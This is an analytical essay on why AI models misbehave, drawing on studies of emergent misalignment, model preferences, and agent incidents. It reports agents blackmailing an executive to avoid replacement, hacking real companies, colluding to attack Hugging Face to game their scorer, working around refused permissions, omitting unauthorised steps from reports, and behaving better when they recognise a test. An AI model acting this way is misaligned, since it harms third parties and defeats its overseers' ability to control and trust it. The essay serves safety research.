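The most powerful of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a part. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to sarcastic descriptions of what not to do.

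Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training because the training text contains so many. When fine-tuning then rewards the model for producing insecure code, one easy way to produce it is to strengthen a character who would write such code, but that character would also recommend robbing a bank. Some models that reason in words before answering mentioned a "bad boy persona" after OpenAI had rewarded them for bad answers.

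Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model could learn to play a villain from ordinary human writing, although finding such stories afterwards does not prove that these models learned it from them.

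### Misjudged weight, or knowledge put to bad use?

A model playing a villain seems to need some knowledge of what is wrong, or it could not tell which answers suit the part. Results from OpenAI support this. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated a misaligned model's harmful answers by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. The examples contained no moral instruction and were far too few to teach ethics from scratch, so the model had presumably kept most of its moral knowledge. Strengthening the toxic persona feature also led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, which suggests that the harmful answers probably weren't caused by a loss of knowledge.

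A child can imitate a pirate without understanding why robbery is wrong. A model might likewise reproduce what villains say because such sentences often occur together in its training text. Researchers could investigate this by asking a fine-tuned model to divide 100 points between a patient's pain and a company's money, first by its own judgement and then as an ethics committee would. If it gave the pain 10 points in its own answer and 90 in the committee's, it would still know what other people think. We couldn't tell whether the 10 was its own judgement or that of a character it was playing. There may be no difference if the model has no settled outlook apart from that character.

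The villain is also a poor match for Paul, because a villain in a story may find other people's pain appealing, which is closer to Caligula's mistake.

These models resemble Prichard's patients in some ways. Many of the patients could still talk sensibly, and had been respectable until their conduct suddenly changed. Researchers who check only that a model's answers are coherent learn about as little about its intellect as doctors learned about a patient's by checking only for delusions. But moral insanity was a disorder of feeling, and nobody has shown that a language model feels anything. The doctors also had to infer a hidden disease from bad conduct, whereas Betley and colleagues caused the change themselves and could compare the altered model with the original.

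### More coherent preferences in more capable models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined what 23 AI models value by giving them pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more consistent choices. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. When choosing among three outcomes, the largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's, which the researchers attribute to training on much the same text.

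Preferences can be coherent without being good, as Caligula shows, and greater ability seemed to bring some values that most people would welcome and others that they would not. More capable models were more opposed to an AI gaining power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. But they were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, which could make it harder for people to correct any bad ones.

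### How many lives for one?

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They inferred this number from many separate choices the model made, rather than asking the model for it.

1. They offered each pair of outcomes repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.
2. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.
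3. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives, U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b*.
4. They worked out which numbers of lives in two countries have equal utility.

Suppose a model's utility for N lives is ln(N) in one country and ln(N) + 2.3 in another. One life in the second country has a utility of 2.3, because ln(1) is 0. Ten lives in the first country have about the same utility, because ln(10) is about 2.3, so the model would trade ten lives in the first country for one in the second. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade American lives for Japanese lives at roughly this rate. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

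If these rates reflect how GPT-4o weighs lives, its mistake resembles Paul's. It gives American lives some weight, but far too little compared with Japanese ones. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4o presumably knows that an American can suffer as much as a Japanese person.

However, the formula can make a modest bias look enormous. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries instead of 1, so that the model's preferences are less sensitive to the number of people saved. The same gap of 2.3 now gives a rate of about 100 to one, because 0.5 × ln(100) is also 2.3. The model favours the second country by the same amount as before, but each extra life adds less utility, so it takes many more lives to make up the difference. A high rate can therefore come from favouring one nationality, from giving too little weight to the number of people saved, or from both.

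### Rates that depend on the question

The models in the original experiment could not say that they valued two groups equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It answered "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option, but again ranked some countries above others when they removed that option. They averaged these ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the study does not exactly repeat the original measurement.

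Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask. This seems too strong for the ranking of countries, since an indifferent model that had to choose would pick at random, which should not produce a consistent order. Something in GPT-4o favours some countries, though perhaps only slightly. Training may also have taught it to answer "no preference", and that answer may not predict how it would rank patients for a hospital. The study does show that nobody should treat "ten American lives for one Japanese life" as GPT-4o's considered opinion.

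The rates of exchange also vary with the task a model is working on, though even a holist would not think that the task changes what a life is worth. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models such choices both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or about four for one.

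In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare countries on qualities such as how interesting their culture is. Changing the writing task significantly altered Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in 33 of 60 comparisons, the most of any model, and the small Llama 3.1 8B's in 15. Greater ability may therefore make preferences more coherent within one kind of task but more variable between tasks, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

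### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The outcomes included saving people of different nationalities and religions. The models' preferences were again coherent, and a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the rest.

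They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plea for more effort won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons, so the models could have done better.

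On this evidence, the models resemble the indifferent manager. But they did react to some consequences. When winning would fund something clearly harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written from prompts that mentioned no sponsor. And a conscientious person might write equally good essays for two charities while strongly preferring one. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' donation advice did match their preferences. A model's ranking of lives may therefore matter most when its job is to choose or advise.

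Preferences might also influence answers that seem purely factual. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests this by asking models to estimate a quantity and promising a donation to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. An honest estimator would ignore the promise, but the paper concludes that models' values silently shape their answers. If that is right, a model that cared about the patient's pain might overestimate how long it will last, and Irene and Paul would then be weighing an estimate already skewed by the model's values.

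## AI agents that state a rule and break it

Many AI models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. They often write out their reasoning before each step. In several recent cases, an agent wrote that something was forbidden or unethical and then did it. Such an agent might resemble Paul, who counts the patient's pain but gives it only 10 points, or the weak-willed manager, who judges correctly and keeps the van back anyway. It might also have got a fact wrong, or repeated a rule without treating it as a reason to stop.

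### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model had a harmless business goal, then read messages showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive meant to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The instructions did not suggest blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. Their developers have since replaced all four. The models hardly ever made such threats when the researchers removed both the change of direction and the threat of replacement.

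Some models named the ethical problem before acting. Grok 3 Beta wrote that blackmail was risky and unethical but might be the most effective option given the threat it faced. Lynch and colleagues quote such passages without counting them, so it is unclear how common they were. A model that wrote this had noticed the objection, but it may have given it too little weight, or judged it correctly and acted on a stronger goal. Removing the threat does not show which, because either kind of model would then have one less reason to blackmail and would behave differently.

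The models blackmailed the executive less often when the instructions told them not to endanger people or use employees' private lives as leverage, so some of them may have missed the relevance of his privacy until the instructions pointed it out. But in some runs a model blackmailed him even though it had just read the rule, and this explanation is less likely for those runs.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it had resorted to blackmail because it thought nobody real would suffer, we would expect more blackmail in the supposed tests. It may have behaved better in them because it expected to be graded, much as Blair suspected that the psychopaths he studied were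 trying to impress the people who could release them. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, and whatever made the scenario convincing in some runs could also have made blackmail more likely.

Good results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported almost none of this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, but that model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

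### Real companies mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In six of the runs, a model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests.

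The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company it was attacking was real | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It might be on the real internet, but was probably in a simulation | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real computers |
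| An internal research model | At first that its target was simulated, later that it was real | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it changed its mind |

A factual error best explains the research model's conduct, because the model changed what it was doing when its belief changed. The woman in Harman's example, who doesn't know there is cyanide in her spoon, would likewise put it down if someone told her. Even so, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it stopped, and Anthropic says it went further than the company would want.

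Mythos 5 also had a fact wrong. It correctly wrote that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When outside computers began installing its software, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. If we treat its belief as true, as the M'Naghten judges would have done for a deluded man, it did no harm.

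But the belief was convenient, and Mythos 5 had reason to doubt it. How sure an agent must be before it acts depends on how it weighs harm against its task. Suppose it gives harm to strangers 90 points and finishing the exercise 10. If the chance that the target is real is *p*, the expected harm is 90*p*, which exceeds 10 when *p* is greater than one in nine. The agent should therefore stop unless it is at least about 89 per cent sure that the target is simulated. With Paul's weights, 10 for the harm and 90 for the exercise, it would carry on even if it knew the target was real. So if Mythos 5 was only fairly confident, it probably also gave too little weight to the risk to other people.

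Opus 4.7's conduct is the hardest to excuse. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This was still a mistake about a non-moral fact, namely whether the company had agreed to be attacked. Anthropic says that models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed this, but it describes such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's runs. In the other two, Opus 4.7 may have known that the company was real and had not agreed, and either thought this mattered little or pursued its goal regardless.

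Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That judgment seems fair to the research model but rather generous to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic was investigating itself. The company is more cautious about drawing conclusions from its newest model being the only one that stopped, because the three models faced different situations.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

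METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a much fuller record of an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, another test of hacking ability. Each agent had to get a hidden code out of a program through one particular weakness, and its instructions said that any other method would fail. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. AI reviewers classified the motives of 100 agents that joined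 in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They judged that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work and 21 wanted to help other agents.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes without using the specified weakness, but they thought the scorer would check their method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. This mistake helps explain why they wanted to break into Hugging Face, but it does not excuse them, because the attack would have been just as wrong if the check had existed.

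The agents knew they didn't have permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. METR found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that thought the attack was part of the task. These checks covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the results matched what the researchers read elsewhere.

Missed relevance may explain more of this behaviour than it seems to. Most of the published passages are about whether the attack was within the task's scope, and few mention the people at Hugging Face who would have to deal with it. An agent can notice that its user has not authorised an action without noticing that the action will hurt anyone. Paul would make a similar mistake if he knew that company policy forbade late deliveries but never thought about the patient. Some agents did raise ethical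 doubts. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so would be a serious ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access.

The best evidence of misjudged weight is an exchange about an email. An agent wanted to send a researcher a polite email asking for access to some data, but first asked the other agents whether they objected. One vetoed the plan as unwanted contact or manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the plan seems to be the one that found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. If so, it ruled out a polite email but accepted a break-in. It could clearly stop for an ethical reason, so a goal that overrode every moral judgement can't be the whole explanation. But it may not have been weighing anything. Training might have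 taught it to refuse any act it recognises as manipulation, whatever else is at stake.

Another agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If "should" expresses a verdict about what it ought to do, the agent gave far too much weight to the fact that other agents were doing the same thing, and was not weak-willed. But "should" can also mean only that continuing was the best way to pass the test, as a burglar might say he should use the back door. In that case the agent may never have reached a moral verdict, or may have reached the right one and ignored it.

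A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the other agents instead, as though the group had the authority to deal with them. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so they may have treated one another's requests as instructions, which would be a mistake about who had the right to give permission.

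### A model that kept going without asking

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also reported its own actions less reliably than its predecessor did.

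According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes continued without asking the user and used outside services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to leave a task unfinished, and Jain said persistence and restraint were difficult to balance. Persistence is useful when a model encounters a broken link, but it can also lead the model to work around a refused permission. A model that has learned to get past both in the same way may know that a refusal is different but give that difference too little weight, or it may not treat the refusal as a reason to stop.

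OpenAI's public explanation describes the model's conduct but not its reasoning, so it fits all four explanations. The inaccurate reports might help researchers choose between them. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. An agent might omit such a step because it recognised that it had done wrong or considered the step unimportant. Researchers could compare how often it omits unauthorised steps and authorised steps of the same size. If it omits mainly the unauthorised ones, it can probably tell the two apart.

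### What an agent's reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can omit the real cause of an act. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Written reasoning can also include considerations that made no difference, so the agent that wrote "peers doing it" might have continued even if it had been alone.

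The Hugging Face transcripts are better evidence than most. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, because that would teach them to make it look good. Agents that wanted to hide their actions from the scorer also showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. They were therefore probably not staging their reasoning, though an honest account can still be wrong about what caused the behavior. This kind of evidence may become scarcer. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, the predecessor of the one OpenAI cancelled, behaved better in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor through its reasoning.

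Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. One reviewing copy failed to make clear that an agent's disguised submission to Hugging Face was malicious. A second copy, asked to check the first one's work, suggested that it might have exaggerated the episode, because the other agents had approved the submission. The second copy had treated the approval of other attackers as permission, which is the kind of mistake METR was investigating. METR's staff noticed this error but expect they missed others.

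Researchers could distinguish between the explanations better by experiment than by reading. They would put the same agent in the same situation many times and change one thing.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Prove that the target is real and its owner has not agreed | The agent stops |
| Missed relevance | Point out the harm, without adding any new fact | The agent stops and its reasoning now mentions the harm |
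| Misjudged weight | Ask how much the harm matters when the agent has no task of its own | It gives the harm a low weight there too |
| Overriding goal | Ask the same question | It gives the harm a high weight but still causes it when it has a task |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because an agent that answers well may be repeating what people like to hear. Researchers could check by asking it to approve or reject another agent's proposal, as the agent that vetoed the email did, so that its answer has consequences.

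METR could not run any of these experiments on the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour.

### Why tests of ability did not give a warning

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a capability test. Such a test provides little evidence of when a system will hold back, and its design can hide cases where one does. Anthropic ran its exercises without the monitoring and filters that protect its public models, to measure everything the models could do. An agent earned credit only by retrieving the hidden text, so the research model that stopped when it recognised a real company would have scored no better than a model too weak to break in.

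Unwanted hacking is also hard to notice during a test of hacking. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that the suit also claims a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the evaluation and let it continue. If that is true, OpenAI made the same mistake as Mythos 5 but was more to blame, since it had designed the test and could have checked. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety, according to Inc. Russia.

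A test of tendency has to give the agent an ordinary task with an opportunity to break a rule, then record whether the agent breaks it without being asked to. OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, completed complex tasks better but was worse at keeping to the limits users had set. Developers therefore have to measure tendency again for each new model.

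These tests also have to be large. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4 per cent chance of catching an agent that misbehaved at that rate. The true rate in Anthropic's case is uncertain, because there were only six cases and four came from the same exercise. But a developer that runs an agent millions of times a day would regularly see even very rare misconduct.

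Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4 did. Making the test more realistic helps, but Mythos 5 encountered the real internet and still decided that it was a simulation. Researchers could tell an agent in half the runs that everything is simulated, tell it nothing in the other half, and compare how often it breaks the rule. An agent that behaved well in only one half would be relying on a belief about whether its environment is real, and in Anthropic's tests such a belief turned out to be false.
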